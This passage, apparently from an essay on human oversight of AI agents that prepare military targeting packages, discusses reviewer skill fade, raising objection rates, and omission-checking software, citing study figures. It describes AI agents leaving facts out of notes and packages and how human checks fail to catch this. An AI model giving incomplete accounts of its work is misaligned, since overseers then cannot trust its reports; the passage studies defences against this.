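A reviewer who looks at the tents and does not recognise them needs practice in reading images. Neither failure training nor planted errors would help her. Regulators require pilots and reactor operators to practise, but the evidence that practice keeps skills from fading is mostly correlational. Practice also does little about the other two problems. An analyst who builds a package every Monday will know Monday's target well, but not the forty she reviews during the rest of the week. She may also have the skill and not use it, like the flight planner who changed his mind in the debriefing.

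A staff whose skill has already faded can still compensate for a while by objecting more readily. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation with the best checker would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start of a breakdown, instead of 21.5 percent, if its people objected to 20 percent of sound items instead of 5 percent. This may be worthwhile in deliberate targeting, where a false alarm often causes only a delay, but in dynamic targeting it could mean losing one sound target in five.

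No remedy aimed at the reviewer can supply evidence that the agent left out. Fox and colleagues instead tested software that lists the facts in the source and then checks whether each one appears in the note. One version flagged 25 percent of the notes with a missing fact and 3 percent of the complete ones, and another flagged 37 percent and 6 percent. On real notes from commercial products, the two versions flagged 52 and 85 percent of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22 and 44 percent of those in which earlier checks had found no omission. Some of those latter flags may have been correct, since the earlier checks could have missed omissions.

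A similar program could check whether each of the informants' reports appears in the warehouse package. It would need access to reports that the agent had not selected. It would also need to link a report about crates leaving on Thursday to the same warehouse, which is harder than checking a note against the one conversation it describes.

These remedies all take time, which the agents were bought to save. A commander who wants no more wrong strikes than before may have to limit how many packages the staff approve in a day, even if the agents can produce more.
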